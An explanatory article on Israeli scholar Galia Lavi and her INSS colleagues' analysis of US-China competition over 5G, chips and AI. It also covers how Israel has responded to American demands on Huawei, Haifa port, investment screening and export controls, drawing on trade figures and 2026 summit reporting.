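# Galia Lavi on US-China technology competition and American pressure on Israel

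## Who is Galia Lavi, and why does US-China rivalry matter to Israel?

Galia Lavi is an Israeli scholar of China at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a policy research institute affiliated with Tel Aviv University. She is deputy director of its Diane and Guilford Glazer Israel-China Policy Center (the Glazer Center), and much of her work is about how Israel can do business with China while relying on China's main rival, the United States, for its security. The two powers compete over 5G mobile networks, computer chips and artificial intelligence. Israel depends on American arms and diplomatic backing, buys more goods from China than from any other country, and has a technology industry whose products both powers want. When Washington tightens its limits on China, Israel has to decide what it will still sell to China, buy from China and let Chinese investors own.

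### A historian of China in a security institute

Lavi trained as a historian at Tel Aviv University, where she took all her degrees, according to her INSS staff page, *Galia Lavi*. She wrote her doctoral dissertation on railways in China during the last decades of the Qing empire, which fell in 1912. She still studies ports and railways, and the page lists her main fields as Chinese involvement in Israel's infrastructure, the Belt and Road Initiative, and the India-Middle East-Europe Economic Corridor (IMEC). The Belt and Road Initiative is China's programme, launched in 2013, to build transport and other links abroad. IMEC is a trade route that the United States, India, the European Union and several other governments announced in 2023, and Lavi heads the INSS project on it.

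Lavi is not an AI specialist. She usually gives AI a sentence or two, as one of the technologies over which the two powers compete. In her 2025 Hebrew chapter, *סין והנורמליזציה* ("China and Normalisation"), she mentions AI and space as fields in which China has tightened its ties with the Gulf states. Her example of American leverage there is G42, an Emirati AI company that had to give up its links with Chinese firms to work with Microsoft. In *Not Starting from Scratch* (2026), on what IMEC can learn from the Belt and Road, she names AI once, along with data centres and quantum computing, as something the corridor might include later. She has written little on the technology contest itself, chiefly a 2019 article with her colleague Hiddai Segev, a short 2021 post titled *Israel-China-US Triangle*, and a 2026 paper with Eldad Shavit.

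Lavi writes in the 2025 chapter that Beijing shapes its whole Middle East policy in light of its relations with Washington. In an earlier interview, ICGS's *In practical terms, China provides the Palestinians zero support* (2024), she said more bluntly that China is "not against Israel, but against the US". If she is right, Israel's quarrels with Beijing are largely a by-product of the US-China rivalry, and Israel can do little to settle them alone.

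INSS dates from 2006, when it absorbed an older strategic studies centre, and it publishes for Israeli decision makers, the defence establishment and the public. Its China programme has had strong ties to the army. Assaf Orion, Lavi's frequent co-author and a director of the Glazer Center, came to INSS in 2015 after 32 years of military service, the last five as head of the General Staff's strategic division, according to INSS's *China-Israel relations Archives*. Matan Vilnai, who led the programme before Orion, is a retired major general and a former ambassador to China. INSS publications carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' alone, so what Orion or another colleague writes is not evidence of what Lavi thinks.

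### American security and the end of arms sales to China

Israel receives more than $3 billion a year in American military aid. Danit Gal notes in *The U.S.-China-Israel Technology Triangle* that the two countries often develop weapons together and coordinate their sale to others. This gives Washington a direct say in where Israeli arms go. In *Israel and American-Chinese Rivalry*, the political scientist Ehud Eiran (2023) gives reasons besides money why Israelis feel great-power pressure more keenly than the citizens of other small states: they long believed that their country's legitimacy depended on the great powers, they fought five major wars in its first 25 years, and about half of the world's Jews live in the United States.

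Even so, according to Eiran, Israeli arms makers began secretly helping to modernise the Chinese army in the late 1970s, more than a decade before the two states opened diplomatic relations in 1992. Military sales dominated the first decade of formal ties, until Washington stopped them in two steps.

The first concerned the Phalcon, an airborne early-warning radar that Israel had agreed to supply to China on a refitted Russian plane. Such an aircraft can spot distant planes and direct a battle from the air. Israel withdrew from the deal in 2000 after the United States objected to China having one. The second affair concerned the Harpy, an Israeli attack drone that China had already bought. In 2005, again under American pressure, Israel stopped servicing the drones. The United States was now objecting to maintenance as well as new sales.

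Neither Eiran nor Gal knows of a direct Israeli arms sale to China since, though Eiran cautions that this is only what is publicly known. Israel's working rule became to bar military sales and encourage civilian ones. Gal writes that Israel also keeps equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, out of its critical infrastructure but resists American calls for a complete ban.

The rule is easy to apply to a radar aircraft. Most states have *export controls*, rules that forbid the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad or require a government licence for it, and nobody disputes that these should cover weapons. *Dual-use technology*, which has both civilian and military uses, is much harder to classify. An advanced chip may end up in a consumer device or in a missile, and the seller often cannot tell which. Gal argues that the spread of such technology is making it harder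 to separate commerce from security, a distinction on which Israel's policy rests. Export controls also do not cover a buyer who acquires the company instead of its product. Governments use *investment screening*, a review of foreign investments for risks to national security, to cover such purchases, and Israel introduced it in late 2019.

### Where Lavi started: the 2017 article and the 2019 volume

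With the arms trade ruled out, Israel and China turned to civilian business, which both governments strongly promoted. In Eiran's view, each time the United States blocked one kind of cooperation, the two countries found another. Israel's cabinet made economic relations with China a priority in May 2013, and talks on a free trade agreement opened in 2016. The talks had produced no agreement by 2023, and Eiran attributes this partly to American worries about technology transfer.

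Lavi's early policy writing dates from this period of growth. In October 2015 she, Jingjie He and Oded Eran published *China and Israel*, an INSS essay on the opportunities and challenges the Belt and Road held for Israel. She set out her early views more fully in an article with Vilnai and Orion for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's visit to Beijing in March 2017. IsraelDefense reprinted it as *Israel and China* (2017). Trade had risen from $8 billion in 2013 to $11 billion in 2016, and the three wanted it to grow further. They recommended closer cooperation in high technology, agriculture, water and medicine, and more Chinese investment in Israeli infrastructure. They also recommended that Israel offer its security and communications expertise to the Belt and Road. They noted that both governments had avoided the word "strategic" in naming their new "comprehensive innovative partnership",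 mindful of Israel's ties to the United States and China's ties to other Middle Eastern states.

The article's condition was that Israel take "every precaution" to preserve its relationship with Washington, but its recommendations contain no such precaution. They name no technology that Israel should withhold and no sector that it should close to Chinese buyers, and the article's one stated complaint against Beijing is about Chinese military help to Iran. This was less odd in early 2017 than it looks now, because the first Trump administration did not publish its National Security Strategy, which put competition with China at the centre of American policy, until that December.

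The tone was warier by the time Orion and Lavi, then still a doctoral student, published an edited volume. *Israel-China Relations* (Orion and Lavi, 2019) contains seven chapters by officials and researchers and appeared as INSS Memorandum 194, following a Hebrew edition of December 2018. Lavi's own chapter, with Rotem Nusem, is about Australia, a Western democracy that profits greatly from trade with China and has had to cope with the resulting security problems, some of which she and Nusem thought relevant to Israel. Doron Ella compared how other countries screen foreign investments.

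The contributors' views differed. In his foreword, Vilnai warned that every Chinese company has a connection to the Chinese government, and that each transaction is a piece of a larger puzzle that the government puts together. Eran was less worried. He thought Israel might gain by keeping good relations with China, India and the United States, just as China does with countries that are one another's enemies. In the closing chapter, *Challenges to Israel's Policy on China*, Orion agreed that the Israeli and Chinese economies suit each other, but he found the "win-win" language of Chinese diplomacy misleading because a small nation and a global powerhouse are not equals. He has since emphasized security more, telling Laura Zhou of the *South China Morning Post* after the war in Gaza had begun that Israel still wants "friendly and fruitful relations" but manages them under considerations of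 national security, "like China does itself".

A recurring complaint in both the article and the volume is that Israel has too few people who know modern China. The 2017 publication called this a glaring lapse. Two years later, Orion wrote that Israel would struggle to run any useful China policy without a revolution in its knowledge of modern China.

### Trade and investment today

The economic relationship that Lavi and her co-authors wanted to expand has grown, but lopsidedly. Xinhua's *China remains Israel's top goods import source in first 3 quarters* (2026) reports the Israeli statistics bureau's figures for January to September 2026. *Israel*, a country page from the Catalan trade agency ACCIÓ, gives each partner's share of Israeli trade in 2025, using United Nations data. The best recent source on investment is *Trends in Chinese Investment in Israel* (INSS, May 2026), by Tomer Fadlon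 and Roy Ben Tzur of the Glazer Center.

| | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's goods imports from, Jan–Sep 2026 | $13.2 billion | $8.74 billion | Xinhua |
| Israel's goods exports to, Jan–Sep 2026 | $2.4 billion | $13.7 billion | Xinhua |
| Share of Israel's imports, 2025 | 21.8% | 10.5% | ACCIÓ |
| Share of Israel's exports, 2025 | 4.8% | 27.5% | ACCIÓ |
| Share of foreign investment in Israel, 2024 | about 3% | about two-thirds | Fadlon and Ben Tzur |

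So Israel ran a deficit of nearly $11 billion with China over those nine months and a surplus of about $5 billion with the United States. The gap is still widening, with imports from China reaching $14.6 billion by the end of October, 22.6 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Israeli imports from China up 22.6 pct in Jan.-Oct* (2026). Goods figures also understate Israel's trade with the United States. Israel's services trade with China is worth a few hundred million dollars, while its services trade with the United States and Europe is worth tens of billions, according to Fadlon (2025) in *Trends in Israel–China Trade in 2024*. High technology, much of it sold as services, is now the largest engine of the Israeli economy, according to Ynet's *Israeli exports hit all-time record of $165 billion in 2025*.

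Fadlon and Ben Tzur put Israel's total goods trade with China in 2025 at a record $21.7 billion. They do not say whether this includes Hong Kong, but it very likely does. Fadlon's total for 2024 was $16.3 billion without Hong Kong and $20.1 billion with it, and Xinhua's percentages imply that Israel imported only about $11.9 billion from the mainland in the first ten months of 2025.

The effect of the rivalry is clearest in chips. Israel gained from it at first. When the United States and China raised tariffs on each other in 2018, Intel sold more to China directly from its Israeli plant, and Gal reports that Israel's semiconductor trade with China rose by 80 per cent that year. According to Fadlon, Israeli chip exports to China were almost $2 billion in 2018 and averaged $1.5 billion a year from 2017 to 2022, but fell to $105 million in 2023 and recovered only to $160 million in 2024.

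Fadlon attributes the collapse to the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. The timing fits, but the act is mainly a subsidy law, and the Commerce Department imposed the broad export controls on advanced chips that October. Chip exports to China from Ireland, where Intel also has a large plant, fell by more than half over the same two years, which supports the idea of a common American cause. Israel's total chip exports still rose from about $5 billion in 2022 to $5.8 billion in 2024, as companies redirected sales to Ireland and the United States. Fadlon also found that exports of other electronics to Hong Kong rose while those to the mainland fell, and he suspects that some Israeli firms use the city as an easier way into the Chinese market.

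Chinese investment has also fallen, from $1.63 billion in 2020, or 6.7 per cent of all foreign investment in Israel, to about $39 million in 2023 (Fadlon and Ben Tzur's abstract gives shekels, but only dollars fit their percentage). It rebounded to some $800 million in 2024, mostly through the purchase of one games company. Fadlon and Ben Tzur attribute the decline to American pressure, Israel's new screening, more cautious investors in China and the war that began in October 2023. Since these causes overlapped, nobody can say how much of the fall was due to American pressure. Gal's account suggests that any such figures are minimums, at least for the earlier years, because Chinese money often arrived through Israeli funds and entrepreneurs had reason to keep quiet about it for fear of losing American customers.

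Fadlon and Ben Tzur think Israeli officials and journalists pay too much attention to Chinese investment, which is small, and too little to Israel's growing dependence on Chinese imports. This dependence is visible on the roads, where by Fadlon's count one new car in five in 2024 came from China. Despite this trade, Lavi described relations in 2025 as at a deep low because Beijing supported Hamas, Iran and the Houthis, at least in words. Mordechai Chaziza's December 2026 article in the newspaper *Maariv*, *סין איבדה את הישראלים* ("China Has Lost the Israelis"), put the share of Israelis with a favourable view of China at 19 per cent.

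## How do Lavi and her colleagues explain the contest over 5G, chips and AI?

Lavi's fullest account of the technology contest appeared in January 2019, a month after Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at American request. American prosecutors accused her of deceiving banks about a Huawei subsidiary in Iran. In *Control of the Global Technology Market*, Segev and Lavi (2019) treated the arrest as part of a larger struggle over who would build the world's 5G mobile networks and set their standards. Colleagues at INSS have since extended the analysis to chips and AI.

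### Networks, standards and four suppliers

Segev and Lavi call control of communications networks a strategic asset because whoever has it can direct the flow of information and decide how to store and use it. Americans worried that Chinese suppliers might spy through their equipment or shut a network down, a concern Segev and Lavi trace in Congress back to 2007. They also quote Mike Burgess, then head of Australia's signals intelligence agency, who warned that infected components in a 5G network could bring down the water, electricity and health systems that depend on it.

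They also think that the country that sets international standards will control future access to the networks, but they do not explain how. Companies from many countries agree on mobile standards in an industry body called 3GPP, which had finished the first full version of the 5G standard by June 2018. A company that shapes the standard earns royalties on its patents and gets a head start in making equipment. These advantages are lucrative, but they do not let a government switch off a foreign network. Supplying and maintaining the equipment comes much closer to giving it that power.

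Segev and Lavi expect 5G to make AI, big data and internet-connected devices work much faster, because they put its speed at one gigabyte per second, ten times that of 4G. This is reasonable for uses such as street cameras, which have to send data to a distant computer and get an answer back quickly. But 5G matters little for building large AI models, which developers train inside data centres. In 2026 the US and Chinese governments argue far more over AI chips than over mobile networks.

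In Segev and Lavi's account, Washington worried most about the small number of suppliers. Only four companies were building 5G networks: Huawei and ZTE of China, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. Samsung of South Korea, which had little experience, was trying to join them. Segev and Lavi were surprised that no American company was among them. They suggested that perhaps the United States had assumed its hold over chips, through Qualcomm and Intel, would be enough to control the whole field, but they cited no source for this.

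Their best evidence for this hold is ZTE, but they get the story wrong. Citing an April 2018 news report, they write that in early 2018, after long negotiations, the US Commerce Department banned American companies from selling components to ZTE for seven years and made it pay penalties, dismiss executives and accept supervision. In fact, ZTE had pleaded guilty to sanctions violations in 2017, and the department imposed the ban in April 2018 because the company had lied about disciplining the staff involved. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. In June it agreed to pay a further $1 billion, replace its board and accept American-appointed monitors. The department lifted the ban in July, six months before the article appeared.

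The seven-year ban lasted three months. The episode supports the suggestion about chips, since one order nearly closed a large company, but it also shows that an American president would trade such an order away. Trump had said publicly that he was working with Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business. Segev and Lavi are also too quick to state as fact that a Chinese ministry founded ZTE as a front for sending agents abroad, since their source is a newspaper report on allegations in court documents.

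By the end of 2018, Australia, New Zealand and Japan had moved against Chinese 5G equipment, while Germany opposed a boycott and France's economy minister said Huawei was welcome. Segev and Lavi concluded that Washington was pressing its allies to choose a side and would eventually press Israel too.

### Israel's exposure in 2019

Segev and Lavi found Israel's networks largely free of Chinese equipment. The Israel Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service, did not let Chinese companies build communications networks, and Israeli operators kept Chinese parts out of theirs. Segev and Lavi inferred from this that Israel had an unofficial policy, but could not tell how strictly it was enforced.

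No official rule covered communications systems inside the ports and railways that Chinese companies were building or running. Shanghai International Port Group, the operator of Haifa's new port, had to plan, pay for and install the communications systems in its own area. In February 2018, a Chinese group won the contract for the electricity and communications systems of Tel Aviv's light railway.

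Huawei also had a development centre in Israel, Toga Networks in Hod Hasharon, which made switches, routers and cloud storage systems. The concern was that veterans of the Israeli army's technology units might take jobs there and bring military knowledge with them.

Chinese brands held 18.33 per cent of Israel's handset market in the last quarter of 2018, according to figures Segev and Lavi took from the web analytics company StatCounter. StatCounter counts website visits, so the figure reflects phones in use rather than sales. Xiaomi accounted for 12.26 percentage points, and Huawei and ZTE together for less than four. Xiaomi does not build mobile networks, so the total is a poor measure of Israel's exposure to Huawei and ZTE, the two companies that worried Washington. Segev and Lavi present the total as a sign of commercial influence, and add that Israel, unlike the United States, had no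 general ban on Chinese phones for soldiers and officials. In 2016 the Chinese company Meizu was among the winners of a tender to supply phones to ministry employees.

Lavi and her colleagues also worry about anything that connects to a network, such as an electric scooter that transmits its rider's location, a civilian drone or a city's surveillance cameras. They give no example of China misusing such a device in Israel.

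### Is selling to China riskier than buying from it?

After discussing Chinese equipment, Segev and Lavi write that selling advanced Israeli technology to China "could be a greater danger". They say Israel blocks all transfers of military and dual-use technology to China but supervises advanced civilian technology less strictly. Because some of that civilian technology is central to the US-China contest, Washington might treat an ordinary, legal sale as help to its main rival, and this reaction is the danger they have in mind, whatever China does with the product.

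History gives this some support. When Israel gave in to Washington over the Phalcon radar aircraft and the Harpy drones, China did not punish it for long. According to *Between Beijing and Washington*, a scholarly history of Israeli technology transfers to China, Beijing blamed the United States, forgave Israel and went on seeking civilian technology. Israelis had feared that China would suspend economic ties, but it did not. Refusing China therefore harmed Israel much less than defying the United States would have.

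But both cases were about weapons. Segev and Lavi name no civilian sale that had caused a crisis, and Israel's large chip sales to China in 2018 had led to no comparable quarrel. Much of this trade came from Intel's plant in Israel, so Washington had little reason to see it as Israeli help to China. Those sales also make it hard to accept that Israel blocked dual-use technology "entirely", unless "dual-use" covers only items on a control list. The American complaints that Israel heard most often in the next two years were about Chinese companies entering Israel, at Haifa port and in 5G.

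The distinction between buying and selling is also less clear than the argument requires. The article presents Toga Networks as a case of Chinese involvement in Israel, but the fear is that Israeli knowledge will leave the country. The same is true when a Chinese investor buys a stake in an Israeli start-up.

The argument works better as a forecast. When the United States restricted advanced chips in October 2022, a civilian product became a controlled one, and Israel's chip exports to China collapsed. Israel lost those sales without any crisis between the American and Israeli governments. But Segev and Lavi don't show that selling to China was more dangerous than buying from it. They never weigh the chance of an American reprisal against the chance of sabotage in a port or a railway, and in 2019 nobody had good figures for either.

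### Leakage through a third country

Israeli technology could also reach China through a third country. INSS lists among Lavi's publications an article on this problem from its journal *Strategic Assessment*, "China–UAE Space Cooperation: Risk or Opportunity for Israel?". The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has space projects with the United States, Israel and China. According to the abstract, information that NASA and the Israeli space agency collect could therefore reach China through the UAE, and Israel might end up in a dispute with Washington over technology it had never sold to China.

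The article starts from the Wolf Amendment, a 2011 American law that restricts NASA's work with China. The law forbids bilateral cooperation with Chinese agencies and Chinese-owned companies unless officials certify that there is no risk of technology transfer (Aerospace Corporation, 2025). It applies to NASA, so it does not stop an Emirati agency from working with NASA on one project and with China on the next.

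Other American rules can stop a third country from working with China. In September 2022 the UAE agreed to send its Rashid 2 rover to the moon on China's Chang'e 7 mission. It later withdrew, and Ling reported in the *South China Morning Post*, citing two unnamed sources, that American restrictions on technology transfer had stopped the plan. The rover contained American parts, and US arms-export rules apply to such parts in any country.

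The Emirates continued to cooperate with China in other ways. The University of Sharjah signed an agreement with a Chinese deep-space laboratory in November 2023, and in 2024 a private Emirati company agreed to develop equipment for the lunar research station China is planning with Russia. In December 2025 a Chinese rocket carried an Emirati satellite into orbit, according to the Lowy Institute's *In space, the UAE is choosing capabilities, not camps*. INSS's *Falcon Shield*, an unsigned post on joint Chinese-Emirati air exercises, calls for strict supervision of Israel's own technology cooperation with the Emirates because they also cooperate with China.

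None of this involves a known leak of Israeli technology. The rover case shows that Washington will act on the possibility of a leak, the reaction Segev and Lavi feared in 2019. The abstract also allows a more hopeful reading, in which the Emirates' success in working with everyone makes wider cooperation in space possible.

### From networks to chips

The fullest INSS analysis of the chip war is *National Technology Plan in Israel* (2024), by Lavi's colleagues Sobelman and T.Z., who trace it to a weakness that China and the United States share. China had planned to make 40 per cent of the chips it needed by 2020, but in 2019 it made only 16 per cent, after investing some $150 billion. The United States led in chip design but made only about 12 per cent of the world's chips, and the shortages of the pandemic years showed how much it depended on factories in Asia.

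Lavi and her colleagues describe the American controls as a series of barriers, each meant to block a way round the one before. Chinese companies may not buy the most advanced AI chips. To design their own, they need design software, most of which is American. If they get the software, they still need a factory, and foreign factories that use American technology may not make the chips for them. If China builds its own factories, it needs machines and people to service them. The controls cover both, as well as the parts China would need to build the machines itself.

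The barriers apply to chips by performance, whoever the customer is. Sobelman and T.Z. explain this by China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the army can use whatever the private sector has. Earlier sanctions had aimed at military buyers, and American chips had reached the army anyway. So Washington stopped trying to sort civilian customers from military ones and banned the product. (They give the threshold as 300 terabytes per second of processing, but the unit is wrong. The limit worked out at 300 trillion calculations per second, at a common level of precision, for chips that also exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more.)

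Like Fadlon, Lavi and her colleagues conflate the CHIPS and Science Act with the export controls, which they treat throughout as part of the act. Their opening dates the act to October 2022, although a later page correctly gives August. The difference matters because the controls are a department's rules, which an administration can tighten or relax without asking Congress, and two administrations have since done so.

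Sobelman and T.Z. expected the loss of American support to delay Chinese chipmakers by at least several years. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is less confident. The United States tightened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024 and blacklisted dozens more Chinese entities in March 2025. Prices in China rose and companies cut staff. But Huawei, which had seemed finished after Washington cut off its access to American technology in 2019, was selling products with advanced Chinese-made chips by 2024. It also reportedly used shell companies to obtain about two million AI chip components from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Controls work better on chipmaking machines, which are heavy and need constant servicing, than on chips, which can be smuggled inside a server.

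### American chips and Chinese open models

Meny Vaknin, also of INSS, argues that the competition has widened from who has the best technology to whose technology other countries use. *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order* (Vaknin, 2026) contrasts the two countries' strategies. The United States tries to keep its lead by controlling chips, chipmaking equipment, computing infrastructure and the leading models, and by organising allies around them. China offers poorer countries training and infrastructure, along with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own computers.

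His main example is two events in Shanghai in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open model that performed nearly as well as the leading American models on some tasks. Xi then announced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with 29 founding members, mostly from the Global South, and promised to train 5,000 AI specialists from developing countries over five years.

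Vaknin thinks China does not need the best models for this to work. If a ministry or university builds its applications on a Chinese model and trains its staff on it, switching becomes expensive, and Western products will be hard to introduce later. This is plausible for large systems, but a user who holds a copy of an open-weight model needs its developer less, as Vaknin partly concedes, and programmers can often swap one model for another with modest effort. WAICO had no settled budget or working methods when he wrote.

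The two strategies he contrasts also affect each other, because American chip controls constrain Chinese open models. Chinese laboratories have avoided the ban on imports by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. The Business Times reported from unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. If that is right, the pace of China's open-model strategy depends partly on US policy.

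### The summits of 2026

In May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, Lavi and Shavit (2026) wrote in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing* that they found no significant breakthrough on trade, technology, Taiwan or Iran. Trump had wanted deals to show for his pressure on China but left with general promises. They judged that Xi had got what he wanted, which was recognition as an equal and a stable framework for relations. They noticed that only the Chinese statements mentioned regular channels for political, diplomatic and military contact. They thought Beijing hoped to use these channels to discuss matters such as technology restrictions before the United States acted alone.

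Lavi and Shavit say little about technology. They list China's semiconductor policies and its limits on rare mineral exports among the unresolved issues, but never mention AI or a particular chip. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* mostly share their verdict and add detail about technology. The Trump administration had approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an AI chip well above the 2022 threshold, but Beijing held up the purchases because it feared becoming more dependent on American technology. A reader of an INSS analysis focused on American denial of technology and China's need for it would not expect this. The forum also records an agreement to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, which Lavi and Shavit leave out.

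Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought the worst omission at the summit was that the two presidents did not reaffirm the October 2025 truce, in which each side had put off new trade and technology restrictions. At the time of the truce, Ofir Dayan had warned in INSS's *The Presidents' Summit* that the restrictions were only suspended and the disputes behind them remained.

Lavi and Shavit called the next meeting, in September, an important test of whether the two leaders could make concrete progress. Trump and Xi made some progress on AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the agreement, along with a White House statement that both would now call the technology "super intelligence". They met again in Shenzhen in November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision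 that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained this.

There was no such progress on chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug on 19 November, with the disputes over AI chips and export controls still unresolved. A new American rule that closes much of the rental route took effect the same day. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*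 (2026) counted the new curbs among the main threats to the détente. Lavi and Shavit's scepticism about technology has therefore held up for chips through two more summits, though the presidents have at least agreed to talk about AI safety.

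## What has Washington asked of Israel, and how has Israel responded?

Washington has made five demands of Israel over China. Orion and Shira Efron list four in INSS's *China below the Radar* (2022): keep Chinese equipment out of 5G networks, stop Chinese involvement in infrastructure, screen foreign investment, and limit the transfer of technology. Lavi adds a fifth, that Israel publicly support American campaigns over human rights in China. Israel complied most readily with the demands that required it to give up the least.

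### Walking between the raindrops

In November 2021, when senior Israeli politicians were facing a public American campaign to limit ties with China, Lavi described Israel's approach in a short post for INSS. She thought Naftali Bennett's new government had not fundamentally changed the policy it inherited from Netanyahu, which she called "walking between the raindrops". Officials assured the Americans that they were attentive to their concerns, but kept the messages vague and non-binding. They made clear promises only in areas where Israel did not intend to use Chinese companies anyway.

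Israel had practical reasons to let these companies stay. Lavi wrote that they bring experience and technologies that Israel lacks, and that they lower the cost of projects "even when they do not win tenders". Presumably she meant that a Chinese bid forces rivals to lower theirs. If so, a government that bars Chinese bidders may pay more even for contracts that an Israeli or European company would have won.

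Lavi wrote that Israel generally avoids joining public statements on human rights because it is often the target of such criticism itself. It made an exception that June, when it joined more than 40 countries in a statement on Xinjiang at the UN Human Rights Council. In October it did not join a similar statement at the General Assembly.

Lavi expected the government to find this policy difficult to continue as the rivalry intensified, but she did not say when or what would force a change. She also named no official, project or promise, so her description has to be tested against particular cases. One statement from that summer, which committed Israel to nothing, fits it well. Orion and Efron recall that before Bennett's first meeting with President Biden, his office announced that Israel took American concerns about China seriously and regarded the matter as one of national security.

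### Did American pressure keep Huawei out?

5G seems to be one of the areas in which Israel could make a firm promise without giving anything up. *The Great Power Competition over 5G Communications* (Segev and Orion, INSS, 2020) reports that Trump, his national security adviser John Bolton and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo all warned Israel about Chinese equipment. *The 5G Tender in Israel and the Global Struggle against Huawei* (Segev, 2020) reports that the American ambassador, David Friedman, discussed the issue in May 2020 with the communications minister and the chairman of the Knesset's foreign affairs and defence committee.

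By then, six mobile operators were competing in three groups for 5G frequencies. On 29 September 2020 the ministry issued the licences and announced that the network had begun operating. Cellcom, Golan and We4G were to use Nokia equipment, while Partner, Hot Mobile and Pelephone were to use Ericsson's. Israel never publicly disqualified Chinese suppliers.

In INSS's *Looking toward 6G* (2020), Segev wrote that with this launch Israel had effectively joined the Clean Network, a US State Department programme that asked countries to keep Chinese suppliers out of their communications systems. Washington started the programme that April with networks and operators, and in August expanded it to app stores, apps, cloud storage and undersea cables. By October, Washington counted more than 40 countries, including Israel, as having "clean" networks. That label applied only to mobile networks, and Segev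 advised Israel to look for gaps in the other areas.

American pressure seems to have changed very little on 5G. Segev wrote that Israel's policy was already stricter than Washington's, and Orion and Efron wrote that Chinese 5G "was not on the agenda in any case". Segev's claim is plausible, because Israel's earlier networks contained no Chinese components, whereas some small American operators had bought Huawei and ZTE equipment. In 2020 Congress was arranging to pay them to remove it.

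American pressure was effective in Britain. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of its networks. By July it had reversed course, after American warnings about intelligence sharing and opposition at home. Israel had no Huawei equipment to remove, whereas one analysis firm put the cost of removing it in Britain at about £6.8 billion, according to Segev.

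American influence may still have played a part. The evidence for an Israeli ban comes from press reports about the Israel Security Agency, which does not publish its reasons. The agency works closely with American intelligence and may have had American wishes in mind when it first kept Chinese companies out. The later warnings cannot have caused a ban that was already in force, though they may have discouraged an operator from asking for an exception. Segev advised Israel to ask Washington for credit for the ban, to offset American complaints about Chinese investment in technology and infrastructure.

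### A desalination plant and a port

In infrastructure, Israel did have a possible Chinese contract to give up. In spring 2020 it was choosing a company to build Sorek B, a very large desalination plant south of Tel Aviv. Hutchison Water, part of the Hong Kong conglomerate CK Hutchison, was one of two finalists and already owned a share of the neighbouring Sorek plant. Pompeo visited Jerusalem on 13 May and said publicly that he did not want the Chinese Communist Party to have access to Israeli infrastructure. Less than two weeks later the government chose the other finalist, the Israeli company IDE.

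News reports credited American pressure for IDE's win, and the timing supports them. A Chinese win had been a real possibility, unlike with 5G, because Israel had let Hutchison reach the final round. But the government said IDE had offered a record low price for its water, so IDE might well have won without Pompeo's visit. If Lavi is right about losing bids, Hutchison's bid may even have helped lower that price.

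Israel kept its contract with a Chinese company to run Haifa's new port terminal, despite American objections. Shanghai International Port Group had won the 25-year concession in 2015, before Washington took much interest in Chinese-run ports. The US Navy's Sixth Fleet visits Haifa, and American officials worried that a Chinese operator could watch its ships and collect intelligence. They warned that the navy might stop visiting, and in 2019 the Senate formally stated its concern. The terminal opened in September 2021, two months before Lavi's post.

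American pressure had a better chance of succeeding before Israel had signed a contract. In May 2020 the government could turn Hutchison down without breaking a promise. To remove the Shanghai company, it would have had to cancel a signed contract, pay compensation and risk a quarrel with Beijing.

### Screening that left out the start-ups

In late 2019, Israel responded to the demand for investment screening by setting up an advisory committee on the national security aspects of foreign investments. The committee advises regulators in fields where a foreign buyer already needs a permit, such as communications, but does not approve or block deals itself. In 2020, for example, another arm of the Hutchison group wanted to regain control of Partner, the mobile operator. Israel's security establishment was examining the request, and Segev and Orion expected it to go to the committee.

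Selling a software start-up usually requires no such permit, so the committee had no regulator to advise. To cover technology, Israel would have had to make investors seek approval for deals that had never needed it. Orion and Efron write that the government designed the mechanism to put economic considerations ahead of national security. It left technology out mainly because it feared that more regulation would slow the high-tech sector, a fear they call justified.

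They describe the mechanism as a partial response to American pressure. That seems fair, since it gave Washington the screening body it had asked for but did not cover the companies whose knowledge Washington most wanted to keep from China. Ofer Granot and Daniel Rosenblatt write in INSS's *Tightened Global Enforcement of US Export Controls* (2023) that Israel has since tightened the mechanism with American encouragement. They say that it implicitly focuses on Chinese investments, but give no details of what changed.

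### How American law reaches Israeli companies

Washington can restrict some Israeli technology sales without Israel's agreement by using *extraterritorial controls*, which are export rules that a state applies to companies and goods outside its borders. Granot and Rosenblatt explain how these controls work and why an Israeli company can break them without breaking Israeli law.

The rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls dual-use exports. Under its foreign direct product rules, the seller of a product made abroad needs an American licence if the manufacturer used certain American software, technology or equipment and the product is going to a restricted buyer or country. This holds even if the seller is not American and the product has never been in the United States. The bureau had issued ten such rules by 2023, including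 one from August 2020 that covers sales to Huawei.

If an Israeli company makes a component on American machines that the rule covers and sells it to Huawei, the sale may be legal in Israel, which has not copied Washington's restrictions on China. Without an American licence, however, it would still violate American law.

Granot and Rosenblatt give the example of Seagate, the hard drive maker. Between August 2020 and September 2021, it sold Huawei 7.4 million drives, manufactured outside the United States, for about $1.1 billion. Huawei's two other suppliers had stopped selling until they could get licences. Seagate kept selling and became the only supplier. It also signed a strategic cooperation agreement with Huawei and gave it credit to pay for the drives.

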